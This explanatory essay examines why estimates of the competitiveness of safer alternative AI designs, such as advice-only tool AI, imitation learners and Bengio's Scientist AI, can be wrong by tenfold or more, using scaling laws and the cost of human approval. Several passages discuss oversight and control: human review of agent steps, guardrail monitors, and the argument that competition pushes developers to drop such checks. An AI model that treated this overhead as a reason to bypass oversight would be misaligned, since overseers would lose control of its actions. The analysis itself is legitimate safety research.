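# Why estimates of how competitive alternative AI designs are can be wrong by factors of ten or more

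## What it means for one AI design to be competitive with another

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often propose alternatives to the usual way of building AI systems. A developer could build a system that only gives advice and leaves the acting to people. Other options are to train a system to copy recorded human behaviour, rather than reward it for the results of its own attempts, or to use only models whose internal steps a person can follow. Each such proposal is an *alternative design*, and the commonly used design people compare it with is the *standard design*. The alternative may well be safer, but developers will want to know what they would give up by using it. Usually nobody has built it at full size, so they have to rely on estimates.

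An alternative AI design's *competitiveness* is how close it comes to the standard design in performance, cost and date of availability. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. In such a race, a design that costs slightly more than the standard one might still find users, but one that costs 20 times more would probably need the support of a law or treaty.

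### Performance, cost and date

A design can do well on one of those components and badly on another. Kokotajlo (2020) named each one in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, and cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less than they do to build or run. It is date-competitive to the extent that its makers can finish it sooner, or at least not much later. Kokotajlo searched an online forum of alignment researchers for the word "competitive" and found that people mostly meant performance, sometimes cost, and sometimes both, so two researchers who agree on every fact about a design can still disagree about whether it is competitive.

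Which component matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo sketched some futures to show this, without claiming that any was likely. In one, an AI system at a single laboratory reaches a threshold and then improves so quickly that its owners gain control of events. A rival whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but arrives 100 days later, loses. In another, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy across several decades. The date hardly matters in that case, and the designs with the best mix of performance and cost win. In a third, factions fight a long cold war in which clever strategy matters more than wealth, so each wants the most capable AI advisers and cares much less what they cost.

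The same safety proposal can therefore look hopeless or fine depending on the scenario. Kokotajlo guessed that iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme that trains AI systems to imitate people and then scales them up step by step, was decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. In the fast scenario, these weaknesses do little harm, because the first project to come near the threshold could attract enough investment to pay the extra cost. In the slow economic scenario, they could be enough to make the proposal fail.

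Two months later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divided competitiveness differently. A design has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could train it without losing that lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Training competitiveness combines Kokotajlo's cost and date, and it depends on which team is doing the training. A team that is a year ahead would keep its lead after a six-month delay, but a team that is three months ahead would not. Hubinger's performance test also differs from Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo compared a system with its rivals, whereas Hubinger compared it with a list of uses, so a design could do every job on the list and still be worse than its rivals.

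Hubinger attached many conditions when applying these tests. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its own attempts, seemed to need more resources than plain language modelling, because a complex environment is hard to simulate and the system learns little from each attempt. But that comparison doesn't matter if powerful systems can't be built without reinforcement learning. Hubinger thought imitating human language would probably be competitive for general decision-making but probably not for fine motor control. These judgements were reasonable for 2020, but Hubinger didn't quantify them.

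### The alignment tax

The extra cost or lost performance of an aligned AI system, compared with an unaligned one, is usually called the *alignment tax*. "Aligned" here means roughly that the system tries to do what people want. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used the term for the cost of insisting on aligned systems. Developers and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can try to reduce it.

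Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax much as Kokotajlo had divided competitiveness. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) lists performance taxes, development taxes (staff, compute and payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike also proposed a way to convert lost performance into money. If the aligned model does worse than the unaligned one at some task, the developer gives it more compute per answer until it does equally well, and the extra compute is the tax. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In Leike's next example, the developer generates four answers on a tenth of all tasks. He put this tax at 40%, but by his own definition it should be 30%, because the unaligned model would have needed one of the four answers anyway.

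The tax can be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. Leike reported that people preferred its answers to those of the original, even when the InstructGPT model was more than 100 times smaller. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 cost. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the cost of a larger model.

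A developer can bear a higher tax when it applies to a smaller share of total costs. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But suppose a developer uses AI systems to do alignment research, and that before any tax this work would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%. Leike thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for this kind of work.

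It also matters where the resources come from. The economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking safety compute from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them. In Kokotajlo's terms, the laboratory can choose whether to become less competitive on cost and service or on date.

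### A standard, and a warning about estimates

In a February 2017 essay, Paul Christiano had already set a demanding standard for the size of the tax. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. More precisely, he would count an alignment strategy as a success if its additional costs were sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and running overhead falls as AI systems become more powerful and converges to zero.

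Christiano accepted that society would be able and willing to sacrifice some efficiency for alignment, but he had two reasons for asking for designs that sacrifice almost none. First, a developer cannot adopt a much less efficient technique alone, because the most efficient systems will then come from whoever accepts the most risk, and the more efficiency a technique sacrifices, the harder it is for companies and countries to agree to use it. The second reason matters most here. Christiano wrote that it is easy to tell that a design is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell exactly how uncompetitive an uncompetitive design will be.

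A proposal that forbids a useful technique is clearly not competitive in general. Estimating how uncompetitive it is requires knowing what the technique would have contributed at a scale nobody has reached, and how well people could work around its absence if they tried. Christiano thought that a stricter standard would keep researchers honest, since without this information they may decide that the disadvantage is probably tolerable. The same ignorance can also lead people to dismiss an alternative design as far too uncompetitive.

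The safety tax also changes as the technology becomes more capable, and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, proposed treating it as a function of capability. Engineers can solve some safety problems once and then keep applying the solution with little extra effort. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work in larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology opens new routes of attack, so defenders have to keep up. Many problems are a mixture, requiring one large effort followed by a small ongoing one.

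Cotton-Barratt measured both capability and safety by the resources that people have invested in them and plotted one against the other on logarithmic axes. A constant tax appears as a line at 45 degrees, and a tax that rises with capability appears as a steeper line. He thought the typical curve would have a peak, because powerless technology needs little safety work and mature technology needs only a steady amount, but in between people must do safety research as well as implement safety measures. He expected the peak for AI to come, probably, in the period of mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. He thought the height of the peak mattered most for whether people could coordinate to provide the resources, followed by how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. A measurement of today's tax gives one point on this curve and does not show whether the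 peak lies ahead.

### Training loss, compute and scaling laws

Researchers can define the overhead exactly when they compare ways of building and training language models. They measure the resources used by *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and quality by *training loss*, the prediction error that training reduces. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its training loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers usually report this loss for text held back from training. A training loss of 2.39, in units called nats, means that the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. That number of tokens is the *perplexity*, another way of expressing the same loss.

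Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called training loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a common metric for comparing developers in a November 2026 post, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But as Kaplan pointed out, training loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as helpful assistants. Two designs with equal training loss could still differ in capability after that stage.

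A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to its training compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared standard language models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which can fill in several at once. They fixed five compute budgets between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. At each budget they trained models of seven to ten sizes, giving the small models more text and the large ones less, and found the lowest training loss for that budget. On logarithmic axes these five losses lay close to a straight line, which is the scaling law.

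The usual general form is

L = E + a·C^(−α)

where L is the training loss and C the compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. The rest, a·C^(−α), is the *reducible* training loss. The constant a sets its size and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Language models have small exponents. With α = 0.06, ten times the compute removes only about 13% of the reducible training loss.

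### The compute multiplier

The *compute multiplier*, m, is the number of times more compute the alternative design needs to match the standard design at a stated level of performance. Wang and colleagues define the same ratio at a fixed training loss. Write the standard design's constants with a subscript 1 and the alternative's with a subscript 2. If the standard design uses compute C, the alternative matches it with compute m·C, so

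E₂ + a₂·(mC)^(−α₂) = E₁ + a₁·C^(−α₁).

Everything now depends on which constants differ.

Suppose first that the floors and the exponents are equal. The floors cancel, and so does C, which leaves

m = (a₂/a₁)^(1/α).

There is no C in the answer. The alternative has a *constant overhead*: it needs twice the compute, or five times, at every scale.

If the floors are equal but the alternative has a smaller exponent, C does not cancel:

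m = (a₂/a₁)^(1/α₂) · C^(α₁/α₂ − 1).

The power of C is positive, so m rises without limit. This is a *growing overhead*. With exponents of 0.06 and 0.05 the power is 0.06/0.05 − 1 = 0.2, and the multiplier grows tenfold over five orders of magnitude of compute. A design that needs twice the compute of the standard one in an experiment at 10²⁰ operations would need 20 times as much at 10²⁵. (If the alternative's exponent is the larger one, the multiplier shrinks, and eventually the alternative becomes the cheaper design.)

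In the last case, the alternative has the higher floor, E₂. As the standard design gets more compute, its training loss eventually falls to E₂, at the compute C where a₁·C^(−α₁) = E₂ − E₁. From that point on, no amount of compute lets the alternative match it. This limit on the alternative's performance is called a *lower ceiling*. m rises steeply well before C reaches that point.

These cases can look alike in a small experiment. For example, three alternative designs could each have a multiplier of 2.25 at 10²⁰ operations. The first has a constant overhead. The second has a growing overhead, with the exponents in the ratio of 6 to 5. The third differs from the standard design only in having a floor of 1.6 instead of 1.5. This third case assumes that the standard design has an exponent of 0.147 and a training loss of 2.39 at 10²⁰ operations, which are about the values for Wang and colleagues'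 standard models when the fit includes a floor of 1.5.

| Compute of the standard design | Constant overhead | Growing overhead | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10²³ | 2.25 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.25 | 22.5 | about 600 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.25 | 57 | no amount is enough |

At 10²⁰ operations, all three alternatives would show a training loss about 4% or 5% worse than the standard design's. A developer who had experimented only at that scale could not tell a design that always needs 2.25 times as much compute from one that can no longer compete at all once training reaches a scale somewhat below 3×10²⁶ operations. The loss floors in the example differ by a tenth of a nat.

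A constant overhead doesn't meet Christiano's 2017 standard, which requires the fraction of compute spent on overhead to converge to zero. A design whose multiplier m stays at 2 always spends half its compute on overhead. A design meets the standard only if m falls towards 1. A constant overhead may still be good enough in practice, since a developer can plan for a known factor and wait for cheaper hardware to offset it.

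### Small gaps in training loss are large gaps in compute

The formula for constant overhead raises the ratio a₂/a₁ to the power 1/α. At equal compute, that ratio is the alternative's reducible training loss divided by the standard design's. With α = 0.06 the power is almost 17, so modest differences in loss imply large differences in compute. If the alternative's reducible training loss is 2% higher, it needs about 1.4 times the compute to match the standard design. The multiplier is about 2.3 for a 5% gap, nearly 5 for 10%, and about 10 for 15%.

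A report that an alternative comes "within 15%" of the standard design and a report that it needs ten times the compute can therefore describe the same pair of models. Small errors in measured loss also become large errors in estimated compute. If the experimenters tuned the standard design carefully but gave the alternative a poor learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes), and this raised its training loss by 5%, they would overstate the compute it needs by a factor of 2.3. The estimate also depends on the exponent α. The same 15% gap corresponds to about 16 times the compute if α is 0.05 and about 7 times if α is 0.07.

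The value of 0.06 is realistic in that Wang and colleagues fitted 0.0618 for the standard design, but they assumed that the floor is zero, so that all of the training loss is reducible. That assumption is probably false, because when they trained a few larger models, at 3×10²⁰ operations, the training loss was about 1% above the fitted line, as it would be if the line were bending towards a floor. A refit with a floor of 1.5 gave an exponent of 0.147, which lowers the power from nearly 17 to about 7.

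Including a floor in the fit does not shrink the estimated compute gap within the range of the data. If 1.5 of a training loss of 2.39 is floor, a 15% gap in total loss is a 40% gap in the reducible part, and 1.4 to the power of 7 again gives a compute gap of about 10 times. Beyond the data, the two fits give different estimates. Once a standard model's training loss has fallen to 1.8, a 2% gap in total loss means 1.4 times the compute with no floor and about 2.2 times with a floor of 1.5. The results from the five budgets were not enough to determine the floor. Any value between 1.2 and 1.8 fitted nearly as well, with exponents from 0.115 to 0.203, and for at least one diffusion design the choice of floor determined whether its exponent was larger or smaller than the standard design's.

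This problem is most serious in extrapolation. If two designs have exponents of 0.060 and 0.058, the multiplier grows by half over five orders of magnitude. If the exponents are 0.060 and 0.050, it grows tenfold. Researchers have to distinguish these cases using short runs of small models. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by reading their multipliers within the range of compute they had measured, since a little noise in a fitted exponent could otherwise have changed the result substantially. Their multipliers are therefore more trustworthy at 10²⁰ operations, but they provide no information about how the designs compare at 10²⁵.

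### Score at a fixed cost, and cost at a fixed score

Most published comparisons report test scores instead of training loss, which makes the same problem easier to miss. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note by Tom Cunningham from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two ways to compare systems when their scores depend on how much money, time or tokens the user spends. An evaluator can fix the amount spent and compare the scores, as most evaluations do, or fix a score and compare the amounts needed to reach it. The compute multiplier is the second kind of comparison, with training loss as the score.

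Converting a gap in score into a difference in spending requires the slope of the curve that relates the two. Suppose an alternative design scores two points below the standard one at equal spending. If ten times the spending buys 20 points on this test, the alternative can close the gap by spending about 1.3 times as much. If ten times the spending buys only two points, the alternative must spend ten times as much. Both cases could be reported as "only two points worse". Score gaps look most reassuring where the curve has flattened, which is also where they are most expensive to close.

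According to the METR note, a single multiplier fully describes the comparison when the two curves differ only by a multiplicative horizontal shift, meaning that the alternative's curve is the standard one with every expenditure multiplied by the same factor. The multiplier is then the same whichever score the evaluator picks. For training loss, this happens when the curves have equal floors and equal exponents. In any other case, a statement like "this design costs four times as much" is incomplete unless it names the level of performance at which the cost was measured.

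Real systems often don't meet this condition. Cunningham noted that new generations of AI models tend to improve most when spending is high, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. The earlier model has no finite multiplier for such a score, and an average over easier scores would not show this.

The size of the token budget can also distort the comparison. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared how long tasks take people with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve them, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first and can understate the length of the tasks a model can solve. If an alternative design uses more tokens per task than the standard one, for instance because it writes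 out every step for a person to check, a capped test will cut it off sooner. The design will then look less capable, when it may only have needed a larger budget.

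## Arguments made without measurements: tool AI versus agent AI

People argued for years about whether advanced AI systems should act on their own or only give advice, without measuring how competitive the advice-only design would be. A *tool AI*, the alternative design in this dispute, gives information or proposals that people then act on. An *agent AI* carries out actions itself over many steps. Supporters of tool AI expected it to be useful enough, while critics expected agents to drive it out of the market.

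### Google Maps as a picture of advanced AI

Holden Karnofsky worked out the case for tool AI in 2011, while helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. People kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, Karnofsky meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He discussed the charity's views by phone and email with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

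In an exchange with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a program of a few lines for what he called a "Google Maps AGI". The program turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. It then goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts the result of each from a fixed set of data, scores the result and keeps the best action so far. At the end, it reports the best action in a display that lets the user explore the predicted consequences, but it does not carry the action out. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

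Karnofsky (2012) published the argument a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He described a tool and an agent that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent takes the action. Practically all existing software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of AGI. He expected such a system to be "extraordinarily useful" and far safer than an agent.

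That phrase compares the tool with a list of uses, as Hubinger's test of performance competitiveness does, while the critics compared it with a rival agent. Both assessments could be right, since a tool might help cure many diseases and still lose its customers to an agent that worked twice as fast.

Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed, apart from a few simple queries known to be safe, and propose any further collection to its users, who could later drop the reviews that proved unnecessary. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to outrace other teams. He thought this called for security measures against reckless programmers, but he did not argue that a tool would be as fast as an agent.

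Tallinn had come closer to discussing cost in 2011, when he suggested that groups with competing systems would be under enormous pressure to reduce the time a system spends waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed but didn't find this very relevant, because he expected the first group to switch on such a system to gain a decisive advantage, even with a lead of one day. This is Kokotajlo's fast scenario, in which running costs hardly matter compared with the date a system is switched on.

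Tallinn also pointed out that a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple loop that carries out whatever the tool recommends. He meant this as a warning about safety, but if he was right, the two designs would also share nearly everything that is expensive to build. The gap between them would then come from how people use the finished system.

By the end, Tallinn had summarised Karnofsky as at least 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, free of side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of the same scenario below 10%, and probably below 1%. Their estimates differed by a factor of about a hundred, and neither had estimated what the tool would cost.

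Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's founder, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, he argued, among other things, that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously the way people should or will develop AGI.

### The time people take to approve

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a fuller argument about competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its economic part rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed.

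A short calculation shows what follows for tools in general. Suppose that a model takes t minutes for each step of a task, that a person takes h minutes for each approval, and that one approval covers k steps. The agent needs t minutes per step and the tool needs t + h/k, so

tool's time ÷ agent's time = 1 + h/(k·t).

If the model takes one minute per step and each approval takes five, the tool takes 6 times as long as the agent. If the model becomes 100 times faster, the agent needs a hundredth of a minute per step but the tool still needs just over five minutes, so the tool takes about 500 times as long. The table gives the tool's time as a multiple of the agent's for this case and some others.

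| Steps per approval | Length of an approval | Model takes 1 minute per step | Model is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 6 | 501 |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 1.05 | 6 |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 1.5 | 51 |
| 100 | 500 minutes | 6 | 501 |

Gwern was right about the direction. In every row the multiple rises without limit as the model gets faster. This is a growing overhead, but it grows with the model's speed instead of its compute. The tool also has a lower ceiling on speed, since if every step needs a five-minute approval, it can never complete more than 12 steps an hour.

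With one approval per 100 steps, the tool takes 5% longer, while with an approval at every step it takes six times as long. But this saving depends on people being able to review 100 steps in the time they took to review one. If reviewing 100 steps takes 100 times as long, as in the last row, less frequent approval saves no time.

The tool may need no more compute than the agent, because the hardware can work on other tasks while a person reads, so none of these figures is a compute multiplier. But each task takes longer, and the developer has to pay the reviewers. Keeping one model constantly busy takes h/(k·t) reviewers, which is five in the first row and 500 after the speed-up. The delay would matter more than the wages to high-frequency traders, but a company that processes millions of insurance claims would probably care more about the wages.

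The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the approvals. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in one step out of 100, and each mistake takes 1,000 minutes to repair but would have been caught by a reviewer. Mistakes then add an average of 10 minutes to each of the agent's steps, so the agent takes 11 minutes per step and the tool takes 6. After the hundredfold speed-up, the agent takes 10.01 minutes and the tool 5.01, which makes the tool about twice as fast. The agent is faster only if its error rate falls below one in 200.

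Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs, describes how human involvement went from an advantage to a disadvantage. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, but people still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. An estimate of the value of human approval made in 2000 would have had the wrong sign by 2010.

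### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern gave more weight to the argument that an algorithm able to learn which actions to take can also learn which data to study, how long to compute, which experiments to run and how to design its own successor. Gwern concluded that agents would be better than tools even at prediction, the work that tools are supposed to do.

A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes" at some unknown point on a scale from 0 to 1. Locating that point to within an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε random examples. A system that chooses its examples needs only about log₂(1/ε), because it can test the middle of the scale, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. For an error of 1%, that is 100 examples against 7, a factor of 14. For an error of one in a million, it is a million against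 20, a factor of 50,000. Gwern cites this kind of result and notes that it comes from a toy problem. The same essay mentions adaptive experiments, which take more measurements where the results are noisier. These can gain 50% or more over an even allocation, but this is a constant factor that doesn't grow with the precision required.

A tool may not have to give up either gain. Karnofsky's tool could propose the next example and let a person fetch it. In the million-to-one case, it would make 20 requests. At five minutes each, they would take 100 minutes, which is still far better than collecting a million random examples. Other "actions" on Gwern's list happen entirely inside the computer, such as concentrating on the relevant parts of an input or changing the learning rate during training. Developers use both in systems that only predict or classify. These techniques improve systems, but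 they don't separate a tool from an agent as Karnofsky defined them.

Gwern's argument is stronger where the recorded data contain almost nothing useful. A robot arm needs a long sequence of precise movements to grip an object. With 10 possible movements at each of 20 moments, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a data set of random sequences would probably include no successful grip. A system that can try a movement, see that it came close and try a variation will find a successful grip much sooner.

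Both sides of this debate cite AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict human players' moves in the game of Go and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern sees this as evidence for the value of acting, because self-play let the program explore positions that never occurred in the human games. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example to support a non-agentic design, crediting the artificial games that AlphaGo could generate from rules that fit on one page. Self-play involved both acting and generating games, and all the actions took place in a simulation, so the example can't settle which of the two mattered.

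### The inclusion argument

Gwern also offered what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. The possible tools are therefore a subset of the possible agents. If T is the set of tools, A the set of agents and V(x) the performance of system x, then

max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T.

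The inequality is correct, but it shows only that the best agent is no worse than the best tool. It is consistent with a gap of zero, 5% or a factor of 1,000. Gwern acknowledged that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

It also compares the best members of each set, which a developer with a limited budget may never find. Gwern stated two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. Gwern also granted that agents are harder to implement, can need much more computation to train, and may use data either more or less efficiently. Gwern still expected them to perform better in the end, with a gap that "probably grows" as hardware and data sets get bigger.

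In scaling-law terms, this describes an agent that starts behind but improves faster as compute grows. Suppose the agent's exponent is 0.06 and the tool's is 0.05, with equal floors, and that the tool needs a tenth of the compute to match an agent that uses 10²⁰ operations. The two designs then perform equally well at 10²⁵ operations, and the tool needs 10 times the compute to match an agent that uses 10³⁰. The inclusion argument holds at all of these scales, but a developer working below 10²⁵ operations would still be right to build the tool.

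After learning more about reinforcement learning, Karnofsky came to think it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, a possibility he had earlier considered but intuitively felt was unlikely. He also doubted that his distinction was important, because he had noticed that AI researchers were not using it to answer the warnings about AI. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced a broader change in his views on AI risk. He gave his reasons in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he then worked. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, and he did not estimate how much easier an agent would be to build.

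### Prediction, services and spreadsheets

The computer scientist Boaz Barak used large language models to make a new argument for tool AI. He replied to Gwern that the intelligence of these models comes mainly from training on static data. He described chatbots of the GPT-3.5 generation as a huge model trained to predict text, which he called an "intelligence forklift", with a light adapter on top that makes it useful. By his account, the huge model took 99.9% of the computation. He accepted that people would build agents, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

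Barak argued that what he described as 3.6 trillion training steps would be impossible if the system had to act and wait for a reward each time. At one second per action, that many actions in sequence would take about 114,000 years, but a million copies acting in parallel would need about six weeks. Training runs also make far fewer updates than this, because each update covers a large batch of text. The argument is therefore strongest where actions are slow or hard to run in parallel, as in a laboratory or a business, and much weaker for computer programs and simulated games.

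The 99.9% is a share of compute, and the share of performance could be very different. Removing the last 0.1% would save almost no compute and might ruin the product. The figure also describes training as it was at the time. In Kaplan's 2026 description, models learn to write code and solve science problems in the reinforcement learning stage, which sounds like much more than a light adapter. The training method also does not determine whether a model is a tool. A chatbot can learn from rewards and still only answer questions, and someone can turn a model trained purely on prediction into an agent by putting it in Tallinn's loop.

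Another objection to Gwern is that much software has remained a tool. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until someone uses them, and agent versions did not replace them during the decades when they spread. This is decent evidence that people don't always want more autonomous software. It is weaker evidence about cost, because for most of that time nobody could have built a competent agent to do the same work. In the other direction, Gwern reports that YouTube switched from a recommender that predicted the next video to one that used reinforcement learning to account for later effects. A lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, but that ranking doesn't show how large the improvement was.

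Gwern argued that Google Maps had become an agent because Google constantly experiments on users and adjusts the service to increase traffic and advertising revenue. That definition is so broad that few successful tools would still count as tools. The claim that tools turn into agents would then be true, but it would be of little use in estimating the disadvantage of keeping a person in charge of the final step.

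Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many AI services, each for its own kind of task. Gwern summarises its economic claim as a prediction that narrow tools will win despite the benefits of agency. Nick Bostrom had argued the opposite in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage Gwern quotes, he wrote that special-purpose software for every task in the economy would be infeasible, and that some of the tasks would have changed before anyone finished it. The disagreement is about whether building and updating thousands of narrow systems costs more than building one general system. As Gwern presents them, both positions are predictions about which approach costs less, and neither includes an estimate of the costs.

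### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues have since described a non-agentic design, called Scientist AI, in much more detail. It has two main parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what caused its observations. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is, with every extra bit of description halving the theory's initial probability. An *inference machine*, a neural network, then answers a question with a probability that approximates the average of the theories' predictions. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training gives it no reason to prefer one state of the world to another.

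To address Gwern's point about choosing data, the design includes a further network that proposes experiments, favouring those that should most reduce the uncertainty between theories. The network learns to do this from simulated results, and people decide whether to run each experiment. A five-minute approval adds about 0.05% to the length of a week-long experiment, but it makes a one-second software test take about 300 times as long. Staying non-agentic could therefore slow work very little in biology but severely in programming.

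Bengio and colleagues argue that the system could need much less real-world data than a language model, because describing how the world works takes less information than answering every question about it. The world model can then generate as much artificial training data as the developer can afford. They conclude that only computation would limit the inference machine, and that its answers converge on the correct probabilities as computation increases. In the notation of scaling laws, this is a claim that the design's loss floor E is no higher than a language model's. The compute needed to approach that floor depends on the constant a and the exponent α, which convergence doesn't determine. Exact inference is intractable, so the system could need a lot of compute.

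They acknowledge that little evidence exists at scale. Researchers had tried the main methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. Designs with an explicit world model do very well in games, where the rules are known, but have generally done less well where they must learn the model themselves.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the risk of an agent's actions and blocks the dangerous ones. They require it to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, which adds compute. If checking a step takes m times the agent's own compute, the two together use 1 + m times as much as the agent alone, or twice as much when m is 1 and 11 times as much when m is 10. An automatic check can speed up along with the agent, while a person's reading speed stays the same, so the guardrail might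 replace the growing relative overhead that Amdahl's law predicts for human review with a constant one.

Human review would restore some of the growth. With the model that is 100 times faster and a guardrail that takes as long per step as the agent, the total is 2 times the agent's time. If a person also spends five minutes on one step in every 1,000, it rises to 2.5 times. Another hundredfold speed-up would raise it to 52 times.

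The guardrail could also arrive soonest, because the short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model for the job, while the full design needs training from scratch by a new method. The fine-tuned version, which has weaker safety guarantees, would then be more date-competitive.

### What the numbers in the debate refer to

The few numbers in this debate don't measure the tool's overhead. Tallinn gave the probability of a scenario, and Barak gave the share of compute that goes into prediction. Gwern's example of a trader who causes half of the delay is hypothetical. Karnofsky, Gwern and Drexler argued which direction the overhead would go but didn't estimate its size. Bengio and colleagues did the same when they argued that their design would need less data.

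Arguments like these can show which design is more competitive if their conditions hold. The inclusion argument does so for developers who can search without limit, and the Amdahl argument does so where reviewers catch few costly mistakes. The Amdahl argument also shows that the gap grows as long as models speed up and reviewers don't. To measure the size of the gap, someone would have to time the reviewers, count the mistakes they catch and train both kinds of system. If two people accept all of Gwern's economic premises and expect models to become 100 times faster, one can still estimate the tool's overhead at 6 times and the other at 501 times, depending on how long they think a person needs to check 100 steps.

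## What theorems can and cannot establish about overhead

A theorem can supply a growth rate that holds at every scale and doesn't rest on anyone's guess, which the debate about tool AI lacked. The best-known such theorem about an alternative design concerns imitation learning, which trains a system to copy recorded behaviour. For more than a decade, the theorem seemed to show that imitators fall further behind as tasks get longer.

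### One mistake leads to another

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. An expert, which may be a person or another program, performs a task many times, and the learner trains to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the learner's errors can compound. Suppose that in the situations the expert meets, the learner picks a wrong action with an average probability of ε per step, and each step is worth at most one unit of reward. Over T steps, the learner can then earn up to εT² less than the expert.

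The square comes from situations that are missing from the recordings. A program that learned to drive from recordings of a careful driver may drift towards the edge of the road. The driver never did this, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the program may keep making mistakes until the end of the trip.

With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the shortfall could be as large as 100 units out of 1,000. If each mistake lost one unit and had no further effect, the shortfall would be εT, or 0.1. It reaches 100 only if mistakes compound and are concentrated at the start. Since ε is an average over the steps, the learner could make all its errors on the first step, which it would then get wrong in 10% of runs. If it never recovers, it loses 1,000 units in each of those runs, or 100 on average across all runs. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the steps and the learner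 still never recovers, the average loss is about 48.

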